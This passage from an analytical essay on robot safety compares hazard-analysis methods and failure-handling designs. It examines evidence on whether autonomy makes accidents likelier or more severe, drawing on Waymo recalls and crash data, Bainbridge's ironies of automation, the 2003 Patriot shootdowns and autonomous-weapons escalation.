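The method that Dogramadzi and colleagues propose, *environmental survey hazard analysis*, comes close to filling this gap. They designed it to find non-mission interactions, the encounters that have nothing to do with the robot's task. The analysts begin with the place and divide everything in it into three groups:

- **Features of the environment**, such as rooms, floor surfaces, stairs, light and temperature.
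- **Obstacles and simple objects**, which the analysts sort by shape into points, lines, surfaces and solid bodies. They also note whether a solid body is fixed, movable or moving.
- **Agents**, which move with a purpose. They include people, animals, other robots and simple automatic machines.

For each item, the analysts write down how the robot would normally interact with it, how that could go wrong, what harm could follow and what would reduce the risk.

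The researchers argue that the categories for objects are complete because every object has a shape. This is true but of limited help, because the analyst still has to think of each specific hazard, such as beads spilled on the floor, which the category "surface obstacle" covers.

The trials were small. At a workshop in September 2011, a group of four spent less than two hours on the robot waiter. They identified hazards including wet floors, broken glass and doorsteps, but they needed help from the researchers and left one column of the form empty. Participants who studied a search-and-rescue robot listed burning rooms and sheer drops. They said the method made them consider issues they might otherwise have missed. But they had never done a hazard analysis before, so almost any method might have had that effect.

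The largest trial was a student's 2012 dissertation on a robot that guides residents around a care home. The student's list included full-length mirrors, guide dogs, people on stretchers, and children who play with the robot. The student brainstormed this list without visiting a care home, so the trial is a poor test of a method whose main idea is to survey the actual place.

For the robot with the tea, the survey would be the most likely of the three methods to identify the toddler as a hazard factor, because "children" is an obvious entry under agents. STPA and HAZOP-UML are better for identifying the risk that the gripper opens too soon. It therefore makes sense to survey the home first and use the results to fill in the circumstances in the STPA table. Guiochet objects that STPA does not model scenarios and that it treats users as "controllers", a term that is unclear for people who interact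 closely with a robot. Analysts can get around this by first writing down the task step by step.

### A robot that supports patients during mammography

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) does this for MammoBot, a robot whose two arms are meant to hold up patients who lack the upper-body strength to keep still for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold these patients themselves because of the radiation.

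The researchers worked with radiographers, engineers and a spinal injuries charity to divide the procedure into eight steps. They then applied SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems that Dogramadzi's team had also used on the waiter. They also used STPA, but only for the actions of radiographers and patients.

Radiographers and patients made different kinds of mistake. A radiographer might approve the robot's planned movement without checking the safety margins, or trigger the X-ray before the patient is steady. A patient might misunderstand an instruction, fail to mention discomfort, or move away before the arms have returned to rest. Many of the hazards came from reasonable actions at the wrong moment and could occur without any part breaking.

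The analysis led the team to tighten all 19 original requirements and add eight more. The first requirement originally gave the robot less than one second to respond to a radiographer's command. On its own, this would have made the robot quick to carry out a premature command. The robot must now confirm that the patient is ready and in a valid posture before the one-second limit applies. Another new rule locks the X-ray until the patient is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms, all at the same time.

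These rules target combinations directly, so the study is a good example of what hazard analysis can do. But the team analysed a model of the procedure, and no hospital has yet used the robot on patients. Stefanakos and colleagues accept that their requirements are a starting point for testing and do not prove that the robot is safe. The extra checks could also create a new hazard if they keep patients in an uncomfortable position for longer.

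### A drone that learned to fly

STPA is harder to apply to a robot that has learned its behaviour by trial and error, because its software may have no separate command for avoiding an obstacle. Senczyszyn and colleagues dealt with this by dividing a simulated delivery drone's flight into phases and testing each one under disturbances. They report results for flying around trees:

| Obstacle | Wind (metres per second) | Success rate |
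|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0 | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 | 95% |
| One tree | 9 | 55% |
| One tree | 18 | 40% |
| Three trees | 0 | 90% |

The researchers conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles are like those in its training. This conclusion is generous, because each test consisted of only 20 flights, and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The drone also flew closer to the single tree than the minimum distance of 0.25 metres, even without wind, and the researchers had listed flying this close as a hazard.

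They do not report a test that combined three trees with wind. If the two effects added up, three trees would lower the success rate by 10 percentage points and a wind of 9 metres per second would lower it by another 45, leaving 45%. A much lower rate would reveal an interaction. Twenty more simulated flights would have given a first indication, though only a large interaction would be detectable in such a small sample.

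Senczyszyn and colleagues also proposed retraining the drone in stronger winds and penalising it for flying too close to obstacles, but they leave the results for later work. They state that their method is not guaranteed to find every way the drone could fail.

### Limiting harm without knowing its cause

No search finds every danger, so engineers also need measures that reduce the harm from the ones they missed. The simplest is to reduce the energy that could hurt someone. A 60-kilogram robot moving at one metre per second has 30 joules of kinetic energy. At half that speed it has only 7.5 joules and needs about a quarter of the distance to brake. Slowing down helps whether the cause of a collision is a wrong map, a worn wheel or a running child. If the robot serves tea, keeping the tea at a drinkable temperature helps protect people from burns, whatever makes the cup fall.

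Standards for robots distinguish such built-in measures from active safeguards, such as a speed controller, and from instructions to users. Instructions are usually the weakest of the three. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) quotes an older analysis of industrial accidents, which found that people often misread or overlook instructions and grow complacent after working safely near a danger for a long time. The dock coordinator at the bottling plant may have died because he did not follow an instruction in a manual.

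An independent way to stop the robot also protects against unknown causes of accidents. The patient or radiographer can stop MammoBot by voice or through the control screen, and a separate emergency stop cuts off the motors directly. As with a second detector, the second stop adds much less protection if one fault can disable both, so engineers should check that the two stops do not share a cable, a computer or a power supply.

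A stop also depends on somebody noticing the danger in time, which a robot can avoid by planning for its own failure. *Failing Gracefully* assumes that the robot will fail at some point and asks who would get hurt if it failed now. A robot carrying hot water past a person, for example, can hold the bottle on its far side. To choose a route, the robot adds two costs:

total cost = cost of movement + w × Σ (probability of harm × severity)

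The sum covers every pairing of a robot part or carried item with a nearby person or object. The probability is the chance of harm if a failure occurs, so the robot doesn't need an estimate of how likely the failure is. The weight w sets how much safety matters compared with a short route.

The researchers tested this in simulation with an arm that carried an object over a table and sometimes dropped it. They gave vulnerable objects on the table a severity of 10 and ordinary ones a severity of 2.

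| Route | Cost of movement | Predicted harm | Average harm in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

With the weight w set to 1, the method ranked route 2 first, just ahead of route 3. Route 3 was only 6% longer than route 2 and caused one fourteenth of the harm. Raising w to 1.2 would have been enough to make the robot choose route 3. The method also wrongly predicted that route 1 would be slightly safer than route 3.

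The idea is sound, but these predictions are too rough to rely on. The researchers simulated only about 15 drops per route and no other failures, such as a collapsing arm. Someone also has to tell the robot in advance how vulnerable everything around it is. In the home with the toddler, the method again depends on the robot recognising her.

### When stopping is dangerous

Many of these safeguards stop the robot, but stopping can itself hurt people. The simulator in *Failing Gracefully* represents an emergency stop by removing all control from a joint, and an arm that loses control of its shoulder joint falls onto the table. Brakes that lock when the power goes off would hold the arm up, but they could also keep someone trapped under it. Guiochet lists the walking aid shutting down during use as a hazard because a patient may be halfway out of a chair.

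MammoBot has a similar problem. After a fault, its arms are supposed to move to a position with low force and low stiffness. This makes sense if they are pressing too hard, but a patient who depends on the arms for support could slump when they go slack, and staff cannot hold her during an X-ray.

Engineers should therefore decide what a safe response would be at each stage of a task. For the robot with the tea, the choices might be as follows:

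| Situation | What could happen if the power is cut | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the room | The arm drops and spills the tea | Slow down smoothly and keep the cup level |
| Handing over the cup | The cup falls into the man's lap | Keep hold of the cup and draw back |
| Waiting in a doorway during a fire alarm | The robot blocks the way out | Move aside, then stop |
| Pressing someone against a wall | The brakes lock the arm in place | Let people push the arm away by hand |

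Most of these responses need working software and accurate information about the situation. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian was carrying out a response its designers considered safer than stopping in traffic. After an accident, a robot should move only if it has good evidence that nobody is in the way. Otherwise, it should stay still and call a person. The emergency stop must also remain available in case the software is the problem.

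### Event recorders and investigations

When these measures fail, an investigation can at least reveal a combination that was previously unknown. Winfield and colleagues imagine an elderly woman found collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders aimlessly, having not called for help. They argue that if this happened today, her family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why, and the manufacturer might not have the means to find out.

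They compare this with aviation, where flight recorders store thousands of measurements and national agencies have investigated accidents for more than a century. Investigators ask what happened, why, and what would prevent it from happening again.

A useful recorder for the tea robot would store its commands, its sensor readings and its classification of the people and objects around it. It should also store the software version, the map, and the name of anyone who changed a setting. Investigators of the 2019 pallet accident would have needed this last item to find out who had marked the labelling area as free. MammoBot's revised requirements include timestamps for every change of posture, interruption, fault and confirmation, which would help investigators reconstruct the sequence of human and machine actions.

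The recorder should also cover uneventful hours, because investigators need that data to estimate an interaction. In a home, this record would be very intrusive if it included video. One compromise is to keep detailed recordings only for the few minutes around an incident and simple counts the rest of the time. MammoBot's designers reduced the intrusion by using heat sensors instead of ordinary cameras.

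Most investigations concern events less serious than disasters. According to Winfield and colleagues, staff in England's National Health Service report more than two million safety incidents a year, of which about 50,000 cause moderate or severe harm or death. Airlines and hospitals also investigate near misses, often within days or weeks. Robot companies that did the same would learn about dangerous combinations before all the conditions for an injury were present. They would also have the data to estimate how many incidents are still of new kinds.

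People report their own mistakes more readily if they do not expect punishment. In aviation, information collected by safety investigators may not be used to discipline staff or support legal claims. This rule does not prevent lawsuits or prosecutions, although an injured person's family could fairly object that it protects the company. Courts and police must gather their own evidence, which could include recorder data if the law gives them access.

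Accident records can also show where to look for dangerous combinations. Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with industrial robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal. It concluded that the cause was usually a sequence of events that had been difficult to foresee. This supports the idea that unforeseen combinations can cause accidents, although the sample is small and "difficult to foresee" is a judgement made afterwards.

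Only about 20% of the accidents happened while the robot was running automatically without a disturbance. Many happened while workers were dealing with a fault. Engineers who analyse only the robot's normal task would therefore miss the situations in which most of these people were hurt. For the tea robot, the analysis should also cover what happens when the man tries to free a stuck cup, when his daughter updates the map, and when someone wipes up a spill while the robot is still on.

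## Whether greater autonomy makes such accidents more likely or more severe

Many accidents in the Finnish study happened while workers were dealing with a fault. A robot that cleared its own faults would have given those workers less reason to go near it, but it would have made more decisions that nobody checked. Greater autonomy can therefore prevent some accidents and cause others. It can also make accidents rarer while making the worst ones more severe.

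### The argument that autonomy increases the danger

The case for expecting more harm rests on four premises:

1. A more autonomous machine handles more of the dealings with its environment, so it has more chances to misjudge them.
2. The people who remain lose the practice, attention and time they need to correct the machine.
3. Machines with identical software make the same errors, so the errors occur together.
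4. Behaviour that a machine has learned is harder to foresee than behaviour that somebody wrote down.

If all four are true, dangerous combinations should become more common, and each should do more damage before anyone stops it.

Driverless cars do take over the job of responding to the environment, and they sometimes misjudge it. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, lists a recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles whose software could make them slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. Either the software did not recognise the zone, or it misjudged a trade-off that a human driver used to make, giving too much weight to avoiding some other hazard.

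These recalls show that machines now make errors of judgement that people used to make. People also drive into floods and roadworks, so only accident rates can show whether there are now more errors.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument that automation weakens the people who supervise it. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by to take over. She argued that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the hardest tasks, which they could not work out how to automate.

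Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner, overshooting and then overcorrecting. This makes it hard to tell whether a problem comes from a fault in the plant or from the operator's adjustments. Yet the operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

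The operator also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't get this preparation.

Monitoring is no easier. Experiments on attention have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, no person can check those decisions as they are made.

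Good automation can hide a fault. For example, a worn wheel might pull a delivery robot to the left. If the software compensates by steering slightly to the right, nobody may notice the wear until it is too severe for the steering to correct. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Her remedies include letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift and training them on simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody knows about, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Where a process can fail within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She added that the most successful automation may need the most operator training,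 because its operators get the least practice.

There is better evidence that automation makes operators less attentive than that it erodes their skills. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators controlled a process more smoothly than inexperienced ones, but these do not measure how quickly experienced operators lose their skill. Recent accidents support the concern about attention. The NTSB found that overreliance on automation contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation. In the Tempe crash, the operator was watching television.

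### A question from Austin to Michigan

Driverless taxis can request help from a remote worker, but this check can fail. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one such incident. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

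The software had stopped correctly, but the remote worker who was meant to be a safeguard overrode it. The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker gave the wrong answer. Bainbridge's point about preparation may explain the error, since a remote worker joins each situation partway through.

The incident is not clear evidence that human drivers do better, though, because five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting. Nobody was hurt.

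### One software change in 3,067 cars

Waymo's earlier trouble with school buses had a different cause. Its cars had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including buses. In mid-September 2025, most of the fleet received software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

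According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the rule had not caused this behaviour before the update. The new prediction method would presumably have been harmless here without the rule. Two acceptable pieces of software therefore became dangerous when combined, and all 3,067 cars with that software had the defect.

The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that the cars were passing more buses, and corrected the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The cars received 12 citations in that time but hit nobody.

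Shared software changes the pattern of accidents even when the average stays the same. Compare two fleets of 1,000 robots:

- In one fleet, each robot has its own 1% chance per year of developing a dangerous fault. About ten robots become faulty each year, and almost never more than 20.
- In the other, there is a 1% chance per year that an update makes every robot faulty. The average is still ten a year, but in practice it is either none or 1,000.

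The second fleet has a 90% chance of going ten years without a fault, so a good record is weak evidence of how bad its worst year could be.

Robots that share a fault do not necessarily have accidents at the same time. The fault that led Waymo cars to pass school buses illegally mattered only when a car encountered a bus, so the incidents were spread over weeks. Errors coincide when one event triggers them all, as when the San Francisco power cut made many cars request help at once.

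The bus problem also supports the premise that the effects of software changes are hard to foresee. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, argues that every correction or new feature can alter a complex system in ways that only more testing will reveal. He adds that nobody can retest a system that is constantly learning, but this applies only to machines that keep learning while they work. A company can freeze each version and test it before release, as Waymo did with its correction for school buses. The September update shows that such testing can still miss a dangerous interaction.

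### The case against

Robot drivers do not drink, fall asleep or look at their phones. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, notes that human drivers were killing more than 30,000 people a year in the United States alone. If a robot avoids most human errors, it can save many lives even if it introduces some unusual errors of its own.

Another advantage is that a correction can be installed across a whole fleet, and Waymo took only 13 days to install the one for school buses. But a correction fixes only the cause that engineers have found. Austin's school district told Education Week (2026) that Waymos kept passing its buses after the recall, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another case on 25 March 2026. At least one later case, on 12 January, involved a human mistake that the update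 could not have prevented.

Bainbridge's argument can also support more automation. If people are poor at supervising machines, it may be most dangerous to have a machine do nearly everything and a person step in without warning. Bainbridge cites a study in which people did worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Risk could therefore rise as a car becomes partly autonomous and fall once it no longer depends on a driver's attention. The two BlueCruise crashes and the death in Tempe fit this pattern, but three crashes are too few to establish it.

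### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

The best evidence on likelihood comes from Waymo's cars, because Waymo publishes its mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared the cars with human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Companies must report even trivial bumps, while people often do not, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Waymo has published its own newer comparison, which runs to June 2026.

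| Comparison | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Likely to be reported to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| | | With injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
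| | | With serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The two sets of injury rates are not directly comparable. For example, Waymo counts every alleged injury and increases the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. This adjustment widens the gap, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

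Both comparisons have other limits:

- **Authorship.** Waymo wrote one of them and supplied the mileage for both. Outsiders can check its crash counts against federal reports, and Teoh and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method.
- **Roads.** Neither includes freeways, and Waymo's cities get little snow.
- **Baseline.** The human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. They show how people actually drive, not how well an alert and sober person could.
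- **Deaths.** At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, 271 million miles would bring about six fatal crashes. Waymo would need to have had none or one for the difference to be statistically convincing, and it does not report deaths separately.
- **Other companies.** The results say nothing about robotaxis whose owners do not publish their mileage.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because their crashes involve fewer people who could be injured. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted involved empty cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined more severe crashes from several companies. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had people inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

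Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent. Empty cars probably exaggerate the reduction in injuries, but they cannot explain most of the reduction in crashes.

On these roads, greater autonomy has very probably made injury crashes less likely. This is strong evidence against the general claim that autonomy increases accidents, though it doesn't show whether the same is true of robots in hospitals or homes.

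### A lower rate with new kinds of accident

An overall crash rate combines many kinds of accident, so it can fall even when new kinds appear. Suppose a robotaxi avoids 90% of the injury crashes that human drivers have, which cuts the rate from 3.77 to about 0.38 per million miles, but also has 0.29 injury crashes per million miles of kinds that human drivers almost never have. Its total is then 0.67, the rate that Waymo reports. This is 82% lower than the human rate, but more than two fifths of the robotaxi's injury crashes are of kinds that human drivers almost never have.

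That split is hypothetical, but the mix of crashes does differ. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front, while for human drivers the two were equally common.

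Waymo's figures show a similar shift. Its injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% below the human benchmark, but rear-end crashes were only 48% below it. As a result, rear-end crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human ones. Many may be other drivers' mistakes, and some could also happen because the robot stops where the driver behind does not expect it to.

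These rates leave out some harms. Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something touched its car. According to Maxwell, city leaders in Austin said that Waymos had obstructed emergency operations, including the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. If a blocked ambulance arrived too late to save someone, that death would not count as a Waymo crash. Cars that pass school buses without hitting a child do not affect the rate either.

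The number of incidents can also increase while the rate per mile falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that US autonomous vehicles had 9.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. But they drove about 3.3 times as far in 2025, so the number of incidents nearly doubled. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, and some of the fall in the rate may come from a reporting change in June 2025 that let companies leave out more minor incidents.

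### Why a success rate is not an accident rate

Robots outside the car industry rarely have injury statistics like these. Their makers usually report how often the robot completes a task. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. General-purpose language models can also control robots, though less reliably. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) describes a test of these models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

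Neither figure measures danger. A robot that packs a car part correctly but strikes a worker with its elbow may count as a success, while one that drops the part into an empty box has failed without hurting anyone.

The more successful of two robots can even be the more dangerous one. Suppose each handles 1,000 parts a day:

| | Robot behind a barrier | Robot beside workers |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 96% | 99% |
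| Failures per day | 40 | 10 |
| Failures that injure someone | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average time between injuries | 2,500 days | 1,000 days |

Better performance can increase the danger by bringing robots closer to people. A robot that fails a quarter as often as another is more dangerous overall if its failures are ten times as likely to hurt someone. This could easily happen in practice, because a company that sees a robot succeed 99% of the time may decide that the robot no longer needs a barrier.

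Measuring an accident rate requires knowing how many hours the robot worked near people, how many people were within its reach, and how many injuries and near misses occurred. A hundred attempts are far too few. Even if all of them succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, and injuries should be much rarer than failures.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Weapons are a better test than robotaxis of how severe an accident could become, because they can kill many people when they go wrong, whereas a robotaxi crash usually involves a few. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people on board.

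The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado, which was returning to its base in Kuwait, as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. A British military inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the aircraft's path changed.

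All three factors contributed to the Tornado's loss. The crew that fired intended to protect themselves from a missile, the identification equipment lacked integrity, and the environment contained a friendly aircraft whose path resembled an attack. A person approved the shot, but this did not prevent the accident.

### How autonomy could make an accident larger

Scharre's argument about autonomous weapons is more about the severity of accidents than their likelihood. He assumes that the weapon works properly in most conditions and asks how much damage it could do before a person corrected it. He distinguishes three kinds of control. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for a person's approval before each attack, a supervised one continues unless a person intervenes, and a fully autonomous one can't be stopped by anyone in time.

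One can express the argument as a product:

damage = harm per wrong action × wrong actions per hour × hours until correction × number of faulty machines

Waymo took eight weeks from the first known case to finish correcting its cars' trouble with school buses, and 3,067 cars had the fault. It did no damage because wrong actions were infrequent and none of them caused a collision. The same fault and delay in an armed fleet could be catastrophic. In Scharre's most extreme case, a weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, while others of the same type do the same.

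The Patriot shootdowns support part of this argument. A person in the loop did not prevent the first wrong shot, and people did not correct the problem in time to prevent the loss of a second aircraft about ten days later. But each mistake destroyed only one aircraft, so human approval may do more to limit the number of wrong shots in a row than to prevent the first.

UNIDIR doubts that teams of people and machines are enough to prevent such accidents. It notes that aerospace research has found that more autonomy can increase the operator's workload and reduce their understanding of what the system is doing. Scharre is more hopeful about teams and would use them wherever possible, because they combine a machine's speed with a person's flexibility.

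UNIDIR also lists "flash war" among the possible results of unintended interactions between autonomous weapons. It might happen like this:

1. One side's system mistakes a patrol for an attack and fires.
2. The other side's system correctly detects the shot and fires back.
3. The first system treats the reply as confirmation of an attack and uses more of its weapons.
4. The exchange grows before either side's commanders understand how it began.

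After the first mistake, both systems could work exactly as designed. Neither side could fully test their interaction in advance, because each keeps its software secret from the other.

### Which steps have evidence

People also start wars by mistake, kill their own side and commit atrocities, as Scharre acknowledges. A fair comparison would therefore be between autonomous weapons and real soldiers who are tired, frightened and short of time. A machine that misidentified aircraft less often than the Patriot crews did could save lives on an ordinary day. But its rare failures might be much larger, and the evidence for this is stronger for some steps in the argument than for others.

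| Step towards catastrophe | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A weapon's computer misidentifies a target | Strong: it happened in 2003 |
| The person who should catch the error approves it | Strong: the Patriot crew did so, and a remote worker made a similar mistake in Austin |
| Many machines share one fault | Strong for cars, and likely for weapons with identical software |
| Many machines act on the fault at once | Good for robotaxis that stopped in traffic, but conjecture for weapons |
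| Opposing systems escalate faster than people can respond | Indirect: automated trading contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010 |
| The exchange grows into mass killing | Conjecture |

Evidence for each early step does not show that the steps would follow one another. A military could break the sequence by limiting how many shots a weapon may fire without new approval, or by running different software in different units. The stock market comparison is also imperfect, because exchanges can halt trading for everyone, but two armies at war have no shared authority that can stop both sides.

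Wallach thinks governments should not wait for evidence of the later steps. He measures risk as probability multiplied by consequences, so the same unpredictability is far riskier in a weapon that can launch a ballistic missile than in one that fires a machine gun. He would prohibit autonomous control of the most powerful weapons and allow at most a few exceptions to a ban on other autonomous weapons.

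This reasoning is persuasive for nuclear weapons, where one error could kill more people than many years of better performance would save. It is less persuasive for a short-range system that shoots down incoming missiles, because requiring human approval could also lead to deaths. Scharre and Wallach wrote in 2016, when few if any weapons selected their own targets, so neither could compare accident rates with and without human approval.
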